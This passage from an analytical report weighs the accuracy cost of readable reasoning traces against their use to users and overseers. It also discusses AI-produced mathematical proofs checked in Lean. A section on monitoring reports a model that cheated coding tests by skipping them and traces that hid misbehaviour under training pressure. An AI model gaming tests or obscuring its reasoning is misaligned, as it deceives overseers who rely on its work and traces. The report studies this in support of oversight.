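| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Using tools (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, and gained far more on following instructions and using tools. The losses are small, but both scores fell at both stages. Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities, and says it accepted this to make the model more versatile.

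This loss comes from later training, but probably not from making the traces readable. Alibaba did most of its known work on the style of the traces before the stage shown in the table's first column. It had an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write the first examples, then discarded responses that were repetitive, looked like guesses, mixed languages inappropriately or suddenly changed style. If that filtering lowered the model's scores, the 83.8 and 68.4 already include the loss.

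To guard against such a loss, Alibaba used few examples in this first round and trained on them only briefly, so that they wouldn't limit what the model could discover during reinforcement learning. The same worry led DeepSeek to train R1-Zero without examples. Alibaba doesn't report what happens with a longer first round.

### Rewarding a model for using the user's language

There is better evidence on the cost of training a model to reason in the language of the question, because several teams ran matched experiments. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, translated grade-school mathematics problems into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian and trained small models on them with GRPO. These are their results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, rewarded without regard to language:

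| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language before | Words in that language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Korean | 46.8% | 61.3% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.3% |

On Ukrainian questions, the model switched almost completely from Ukrainian to English between steps 100 and 250, and accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. In one published example, the model gets a problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and solves it in English at step 200.

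Park and colleagues then repeated the Ukrainian and Korean runs with DeepSeek's language-consistency reward. The model kept to the language of the question and still became more accurate with training, but it improved less than it had without the reward. The researchers put the difference at almost 5 to 10 percentage points in one place, and in another at up to about 30% of the accuracy gained from training. For Ukrainian, 30% of the gain is about 5 points, so the lower end of the range is the safer figure.

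A larger experiment from July 2026 found losses in accuracy of similar size. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on reasoning examples in several languages. They then trained one copy of each model with rewards for correct answers and another with the same rewards plus 0.1 for responding in the language of the question, the same bonus that Mistral used for Magistral.

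They also tried introducing the new language gradually. They first translated 30% of the steps in a set of English traces into the target language and fine-tuned the base model on the mixed traces. During reinforcement learning, a correct response earned the bonus if enough of its steps were in the target language. The required share started at 10% and rose by 10 points whenever at least 90% of the correct responses met it, until it reached 95%.

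The table gives accuracy averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. MMATH combines competition problems of several kinds and is the harder of the two tests.

| Model and test | Correct answers only | Plus language bonus | Gradual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, MMATH | 32.9% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| 4 billion, MMLU-ProX mathematics | 75.8% | 69.0% | 73.9% |
| 8 billion, MMATH | 40.0% | 31.8% | 38.3% |
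| 8 billion, MMLU-ProX mathematics | 81.2% | 77.2% | 79.0% |

The ordinary bonus lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while the gradual method lowered it by about 2 points or less. With either method, the models wrote nearly all their reasoning steps in the language of the question. Without any language reward, they reasoned almost entirely in English.

Much of the usual cost therefore seems to come from how developers introduce the requirement. The gradual version also started from different examples, which could account for some of its advantage. But Wang, Liu and colleagues tested another version with no rising threshold, where the bonus was proportional to the share of steps in the target language. The 4-billion-parameter model's traces switched to that language faster, but the model was less accurate than with the gradual method throughout training, and only slightly more accurate than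 with the ordinary bonus. DeepSeek's reward for R1 was proportional too, although R1 had first learned from examples that kept to one language.

A drop in accuracy on English questions supports the same conclusion, since the models reason in English even without a bonus for using the language of the question. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the English version of MMATH fell from 46.1% to 39.8% with the ordinary bonus, and only to 45.0% with the gradual method. Part of the loss must have come from something other than the difficulty of reasoning in Thai or Korean. The extra reward may have made it harder for the model to learn from the main one.

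This could also explain why Dobler and colleagues found a smaller gap between reasoning in English and in the question's language. Both sets of their runs had a language reward, so any cost of having one at all would have cancelled out in the comparison.

Wang, Liu and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the claim in *Think Natively* that consistency and accuracy can improve together. When they reproduced that paper's method, many of the traces still contained English and Chinese words but had enough of the target language to pass the automated check. With 80% of steps required to be in the target language, 38.2% of the method's responses on MMATH were both correct and consistent. With 95% required, the figure fell to 22.9%, while for the gradual method it fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. A loose check can hide the accuracy lost to readability because it passes traces that are only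 partly in the target language.

Training on a small number of examples doesn't remove the loss of accuracy. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the requested language more often, but its answers were still less accurate. A hundred examples can hardly teach a model to reason well in Telugu, even if they are enough to show it which language to write in.

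A model may also make poorer use of good reasoning written in one of its weaker languages. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models usually answered more accurately when given English translations of Swahili or Telugu traces than when given the originals. The translation might have clarified some wording, but it should not have added any mathematics.

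All these experiments compare reasoning in English with reasoning in another language. They show that a language requirement can lower accuracy considerably when it moves a model out of its best language. The problem was milder for R1 because its questions were mostly in Chinese or English, and its base model knew both well.

### When a mixture beats either language

Mixing languages can also be more useful than reasoning in one alone. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer Korean questions using traces in English, Korean or a mixture of the two. To produce the mixed traces, they told a larger model to reason in English but leave names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They kept only the traces in which Korean made up 5% to 20% of the characters.

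| Model | Traces | Korean language and culture | Translated mathematics | Korean exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion | English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | Mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Kanana, 8 billion | English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Kanana, 8 billion | Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| Kanana, 8 billion | Mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

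Mixed traces did best in five of the six comparisons. The clearest gains were on questions about Korean language and culture, where a model that reasons only in English must translate terms that may have no good English equivalent. Son and colleagues report that such models often mistranslate the question, then drift off topic as they lose track of its original wording.

The evidence on mathematics is weaker. The mixture scored 7.7 points higher than English for one model and 3.1 points lower for the other. The scores are all multiples of 1/129, which suggests that the test had 129 questions, so those differences amount to 10 and 4 questions. Son and colleagues also evaluated each version only once.

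Both models had the chance to learn the style they were tested in, so the result can't be due to unfamiliar text, as it could be when researchers block a language in a finished model. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that requiring one language per trace can reduce accuracy. A mixed trace of this kind would receive very little of DeepSeek's language-consistency reward on a Korean question, because most of its words are English.

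But Son and colleagues designed this mixture, which is much tidier than R1-Zero's and which a bilingual reader could follow easily. Their results support allowing a model to quote a term in its original language, but don't show that the switches a model learns from outcome rewards are equally useful.

### Three kinds of loss

Most of these comparisons report average accuracy, which can stay the same or improve while a model loses a valuable ability. Suppose a model solves each of 90 ordinary problems on a test with probability 0.8, and uses an unusual method to solve each of 10 very hard ones with probability 0.05. After a readability stage, it solves each ordinary problem with probability 0.82, but it has lost the unusual method and can no longer solve the hard ones.

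| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one attempt | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy on the hard problems, one attempt | 5% | 0% |
| All problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 99.6% | 90% |

The developer would see average accuracy improve. The loss is clear only over many attempts, because a method that works once in 20 tries on average has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. The last row may matter most to someone using a model to find a new proof, because one success is enough and a program can check it.

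Researchers have measured success on the hardest problems only in part. DeepSeek divided the LiveCodeBench problems by difficulty, and R1's advantage over R1-Zero was large on the hard ones:

| Difficulty | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 58.8% | 73.3% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Hard | 17.1% | 23.2% | 30.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

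In programming, the rest of R1's training more than made up for whatever the readability stages removed. In mathematics, R1-Zero scored higher on CNMO than on AIME, so CNMO wasn't the harder test for it. This weakens the apparent evidence from CNMO that the readability stages removed more mathematical ability than the rest of the training restored.

Imposing a language seems to reduce accuracy more on harder material. Qi and colleagues made already trained models reason in a requested language by starting each trace with a sentence in that language. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fell from 25.5% to 17.0% on AIME problems and from 40.3% to 33.4% on GPQA, but rose from 70.2% to 71.7% on grade-school mathematics. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' training experiment, the language bonus reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth on MMATH, but by only 5%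 to 9% on the easier test.

Park and colleagues found that training on harder problems also makes models write more in English. After 1,000 training steps on grade-school questions, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters still wrote 88% of its words in Korean on a set of competition problems. When training included harder problems and ran for 2,000 steps, the Korean share was 2.1%, and accuracy on the set had risen from 25.7% to 46.7%. The longer training accounts for some of that rise, but a language requirement would probably have reduced this model's accuracy more than it reduced the accuracy of the models trained on easy questions.

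These results are for harder tests, not specifically for the hardest problems a model can solve. To measure the effect on those problems, researchers would need to find the ones that a model without a given readability stage solves only occasionally, then check how often the model with that stage solves them.

The third kind of loss, in the variety of approaches a model tries, is the least studied. R1 solved 90% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, but DeepSeek gives no such figure for R1-Zero. It does report accuracy when only the most common answer to each question is scored. Both models reach 86.7% on that measure, R1-Zero with 16 responses per question and R1 with 64, but a rare method that works has no effect on the score.

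*Qwen3 Technical Report* does give results for many attempts at each problem, in a comparison of two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model. The numbers in brackets are the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) |
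| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) |

Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but did not help it solve more problems over many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek later used to finish V4, trains a model to copy a teacher token by token. It improved both measures, although the gain over 64 attempts was only one more problem in each year's exam. This result shows that copying a teacher closely needn't narrow what a model can solve, at least when the teacher is stronger. But neither method was a readability stage, and the starting model already reasoned readably.

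Even success over 64 attempts measures variety only indirectly. A model that always uses the same method but makes random slips could score as well as one that tries ten different methods. Telling them apart requires sorting the correct solutions by method, which none of these comparisons includes.

### The missing experiment

Training the same large base model six times could settle the question. One copy would go through a full process like R1's. Four others would each skip one readability stage: the rewriting, the language reward, the filters, or the preference rewards. The sixth would skip all four, because two stages may remove the same thing. If rewriting and filtering both eliminate a useful kind of trace, skipping only one of them would change nothing, and each would look harmless.

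Everything else would have to match. The copy without rewriting should still train on the same R1-Zero traces, in their original form. The copy without filters should train on the same number of traces as the others. For the language reward, a fair comparison might also need a run with an equally large reward for something irrelevant, such as avoiding a particular common word. Wang, Liu and colleagues' results on English questions suggest that an extra reward can do damage on its own, and without such a run, that damage would look like the result of losing language mixing.

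Researchers would then measure all three kinds of loss, with at least two or three runs of each version to allow for chance. If the versions differed only when given many attempts at each problem, the readability stages would have made the model less varied without making it less accurate on average. If the model learned more from unedited traces than from rewritten ones, that would be the first direct support for DeepSeek's suggestion that R1-Zero's raw reasoning had unused potential.

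The cost would be substantial but not prohibitive. DeepSeek puts R1's training at 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the base model or the preparation of examples. Training six versions would cost about $490,000, and training each three times would cost about $1.5 million. A current frontier model would presumably cost more. The closest published experiment is still DeepSeek's ablation, which tested one of the four stages on a model about a hundredth the size of R1.

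## What readable reasoning is worth, and how to get it without suppressing useful strategies

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to weigh an uncertain loss of accuracy against the benefits of readable traces. Those benefits depend on who reads a trace and why, and some don't require the model itself to reason in familiar language.

### Who benefits

Readable reasoning helps users catch a misunderstanding before they act on the answer. Suppose someone asks how many tiles will cover a floor 4 metres by 3, and the model answers 1,200. If the reasoning shows that the model assumed tiles 10 centimetres wide, a user whose tiles are 20 centimetres wide can correct the answer to 300. A short explanation that included the assumption would work just as well as the full trace. Many users would probably prefer it, since participants in a study by Bhambri and colleagues found short summaries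 much easier to follow than R1's traces.

Developers learn more from reading the trace. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that was being trained to write code that passed a set of tests. One trace contains a plan for a function that skips every test and a remark that this should work, after which the model adds the function to the program. A developer who reads this learns that the model is cheating and which loophole to close. During training, the model learned two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all the environments, and the cheating stopped after the team fixed the bugs that allowed them.

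A reasoning trace can show overseers an intention that is hard to see in the model's actions. When OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for cheating, it caught far more if it could read the traces as well as the actions. OpenAI expects this advantage to grow as models do more complicated work, because it is easier to flag a trace that includes "Let's hack" than to find a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code.

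A monitor of this kind depends on words keeping their usual meanings. It could easily read past a word such as o3's "watchers".

### Readable and faithful

A trace is readable if its reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that the total is 408. This trace is readable. To test whether it is also faithful, a researcher could change 340 to 350 and let the model continue from there. If the model then answers 418, its answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 408, it may have reached the answer some other way, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

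A trace can be faithful to the model's computation but hard to read, as when the model relies on a word in a private sense, and it can also be readable but unfaithful. DeepSeek's warning about R1's vivid first-person style is relevant to the second case, because "Wait, I made a mistake" sounds like a person's honest report whether or not it matches the computation, and so may win unwarranted trust. OpenAI found that penalising bad thoughts in a trace during training can also clean up the trace while leaving much of the bad conduct in place.

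Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make traces more informative either. Earlier researchers had reported that traces became more monitorable early in such training, meaning that they reflected the model's internal computation more faithfully and in more detail. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tested this across several model families and training domains. The improvement depended heavily on the training data, especially on whether it was varied and included practice at following instructions, and better reasoning did not by itself make traces more monitorable.

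The same study traced the gains mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the trace. A model that attends more closely to its prompt might, for instance, mention a hint in it more often. That would help a monitor, but it would not make the rest of the trace a better account of how the model reached its answer.

### Measuring readability by usefulness

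Most measures of readability rely on a person or a model to judge whether a trace reads well, so they also reflect the judge's preference for familiar text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) instead tests whether a weaker model can use the trace.

To measure how useful a reasoning trace is to a weaker model, researchers take a trace that led to a correct answer and show the weaker model only the beginning. The weaker model continues the reasoning and gives its own answer. They repeat this with longer beginnings, in steps of 2% of the trace, and average the weaker model's accuracy. For example, if it were right 30% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half and 70% after three quarters, the average would be 50%. A high score means that the trace gives the weaker model useful steps early on, so a trace that skips steps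 only a strong model can fill in should score badly.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The weaker readers were models with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. These are the results for eight of the 12 models, where rank 1 is best:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models | Rank for short traces |
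|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate models were among the least useful to weaker readers, which is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking or R1. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, but the correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17. Developers therefore don't seem to face a steep trade-off between accuracy and usefulness.

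R1 ranks third, although people found its traces tiring and hard to follow. Magistral Small ranks last, although Mistral designed its training method to keep models writing in the user's language. Writing in one language evidently doesn't ensure that a trace includes the steps a weaker reader needs.

Longer traces tended to be more useful and might also give away the answer early, so Roytburg and colleagues checked whether either effect explained the ranking. The ranking changed only moderately when they adjusted for length, and it stayed much the same when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer appeared. The score also gave some indication of how well weak models could verify traces in mathematics and logic, though less for traces that relied on facts. Scores from openly available reward models did not track usefulness, which is another reason not to use them to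 measure clarity.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the measure only to problems that all the large models had solved, which leaves out the hardest problems, where an unusual strategy would be most valuable. They also used models as the readers. Valmeekam and colleagues showed with mazes that a network can benefit from a trace that makes no sense as an account of the problem, so a trace that helps a small model may still mean little to a person.

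### Leaving the trace alone

The least intrusive option is to train on the answer and never score the trace. OpenAI recommends this for its most capable models, because strong training pressure on a trace can make it useless for monitoring. The company accepts that some raw traces will be unfit to show users, and suggests a separate model could summarise or clean them up.

Not training the reasoning trace directly preserves any useful strategy the model has found, however odd it looks. But rewarding answers can still change the reasoning that precedes them.

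OpenAI's recommendation also doesn't stop the language from drifting. It came from work on models that stated their plans in plain English. If a model's traces become as hard to read as R1-Zero's, monitoring loses much of the value OpenAI wanted to protect.

Developers can monitor whether reasoning is becoming harder to read without training on the results. They could run a test like Roytburg and colleagues' at regular points in training to check whether the traces have become less helpful to weaker readers. If the score fell, they could change the examples used to train the model before reinforcement learning, or exclude very improbable tokens from sampling, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. Both changes affect style and could still remove something useful, but neither rewards the model for hiding a particular thought.

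### Translating the reasoning afterwards

Translating a model's reasoning after it has finished is less risky than DeepSeek's rewriting of R1-Zero's traces, which helped determine what R1 learned. The translation changes only what the reader sees. The model and the original trace stay the same, so someone can redo a bad translation.

This worked well for a mathematical proof in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, GPT-5.2 Pro proved a result from a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. Another AI system, Aristotle, fixed minor errors in the proof as it translated it into Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. Several people then used AI tools to turn the formal proof back into prose, fill gaps and connect it to earlier research. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, found the first version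 clunky but good enough to convey the main ideas. After a few revisions, he judged it close to acceptable for a research paper.

The translators had an unusual advantage because every symbol in a Lean proof has an exact meaning, and there is no such reference for a trace full of words used in private senses. The Claude model's answer to Jose at least made its confusion clear, but a less cautious translator might produce a fluent paragraph that means something the original didn't.

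Summaries raise a similar problem, because readers often can't compare them with the original reasoning. When OpenAI released proofs of ten open problems in the summer of 2026, it included a document in which a model reconstructed how each proof was developed. As Willison (2026) notes, the model worked from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, object to OpenAI calling such compressed summaries "reasoning traces".

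The summaries may not be very informative even to experts. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's results in 2016, so few readers could have been better prepared. Yet in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he calls the reasoning document "interesting but opaque". He was willing to presume the proof correct because OpenAI had reportedly formalised it in Lean, but he expected to need time to digest it.

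How much an inaccurate translation matters depends on the reader. A student who wants to understand a theorem loses nothing if a correct explanation differs from the model's own reasoning. An overseer who wants to know whether the model planned to cheat needs that reasoning itself, and a summary that leaves out "Let's hack" is worse than no summary. Monitors should have the original trace even when users see only a translation.

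### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) did this with grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, did best in its "helpful" role by writing correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role by writing wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

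Ordinary reward models often give high scores to polished mistakes. The sneaky prover addresses this weakness by repeatedly producing such mistakes, which the verifier learns to identify using the true answers. As training progressed, people with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions.

The prover trained in this way solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. This may be because the reward also depends on the verifier's score. Suppose the verifier gives a conventional correct solution a score of 0.9 and an unusual correct one a score of 0.4. A reward for correctness alone would treat them equally, but the game favours the conventional one. The method can therefore suppress strategies that work but that the verifier can't follow, the kind of reasoning that people worry R1 lost.

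Using separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions should avoid much of this loss. Developers would first train one model, the solver, only to reach correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the explainer, would rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker checker could verify them, and would earn a reward only if it kept the solver's answer. The solver could keep its unusual strategies because training for the checker would change only the explainer. This takes extra computation, and the explanation may not follow the solver's own argument.

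Mathematicians and AI companies already divide the work in roughly this way, though they don't train a model specially for it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal model found the arguments for the ten proofs. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model afterwards formalised each argument in Lean. In May 2026, after OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in the plane, outside mathematicians wrote a separate paper explaining the proof.

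Lean is an extreme case of a weak verifier. It has no mathematical insight, but it rejects invalid arguments, however clever, unless Lean itself has a bug.

### The local smoothing proof

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows what a reliable checker makes possible. Christopher Sogge posed this conjecture about waves in 1991. A wave can focus sharply for an instant, as ripples from the rim of a round pond do when they meet in the middle. The conjecture is that such focusing can't last, so the average over a stretch of time is much milder than the worst moment.

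Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settled the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about how little room is needed to turn a needle. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) reports that the proof introduces a new auxiliary differential equation. The model produced the proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and put both versions on GitHub, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*.

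Lean accepts a valid step even if no mathematician has seen one like it. A referee might reasonably have been suspicious of an unfamiliar device in a long proof, since most strange proofs of famous conjectures are wrong. With Lean checking the proof, OpenAI could establish the result without making its model argue more conventionally. The case shows that people can trust a result without approving of the reasoning behind it, but it is little evidence of whether that reasoning was readable, because a finished proof is different from the trace that led to it.

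Machine checking still leaves some reading to people. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the original conjecture, which is much less work than following the whole proof. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, and Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

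OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, shows that people can check a proof this way without fully understanding it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists confirmed that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. The prose version is 1,147 pages long, and the physicists wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only in Lean. It is 17 million lines long, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers within a day.

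A readable proof, like a readable reasoning trace, may not be faithful, because it may differ from the proof the machine checked. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If they did, a mathematician could study the paper closely and still not know why the checked proof works.

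### What mathematicians made of the writing

The Navier–Stokes paper, which is 166 pages long, has drawn the most direct criticism for being hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said people had found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in research, said the paper was "not written for humans" but could advance the field after serious rewriting. Both spoke before the local smoothing proof existed.

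Two days before OpenAI announced the local smoothing proof, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited mathematicians, students and enthusiasts to help rewrite the company's earlier papers, which they described as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations. Three days after the announcement, leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London. Hindustan Times reports that many of them criticised the AI companies' conduct, and the newspaper itself describes the companies' recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". These criticisms concern the companies' output in general, so they don't establish how hard the local smoothing proof is to read.

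OpenAI left others to explain that proof. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three approaches that the company tried in the same release. OpenAI published the local smoothing manuscript for any researcher to explain. For a computer science result, it published the model's output and asked a group of experts to write their own account. The group included the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis that the model disproved. For the Yang–Mills result, it let the physicists decide when to publish. OpenAI says it will claim no academic credit, and that members of the expert groups will get credit for what they write.

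### Understanding as the goal

Some mathematicians think a correct proof falls short if nobody understands it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a statement that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published in September, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of results will break this process, because ideas that no mathematician takes up and develops "would never become fully alive".

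In this report's terms, the medallists are warning about a verifiable reward, the correctness of a proof. A correct proof used to be good evidence of understanding because people had to understand a problem to solve it. Once a system can produce proofs without giving anyone that understanding, rewarding proofs alone no longer ensures the understanding mathematicians wanted from them.

There is also a practical case for understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who grasped the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could use them in many kinds of new work, some of it practical. He concedes that this argument won't persuade anyone content to let AI models do the understanding and applying too.

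Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but rejects the medallists' conclusion. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He does not think it is necessarily a flaw if an AI system's proof takes "a village of mathematicians" to interpret.

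The comparison is only partly fair, because people wrote the classification over decades and many of them understood the parts they had written. With an AI proof, mathematicians have to start from the finished text. AI systems also work faster, and if they produce hundreds of results in a month and each takes a group of experts a year to explain, most will never be explained.

Neither side's argument requires a model to search for proofs in a conventional way. The medallists want people to end up with the ideas, and an explanation can provide them if someone writes one after the proof is found. To encourage this, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have historically received for proving open problems.

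Machine checking can't replace readable reasoning in most other work. No program can confirm that a diagnosis is right or a business plan is sound, so the reader has to judge the argument. An agent that edits files or sends messages may also do damage before anyone has written an explanation. Its overseers need a trace they can read while it works, which may be worth a modest loss of accuracy.
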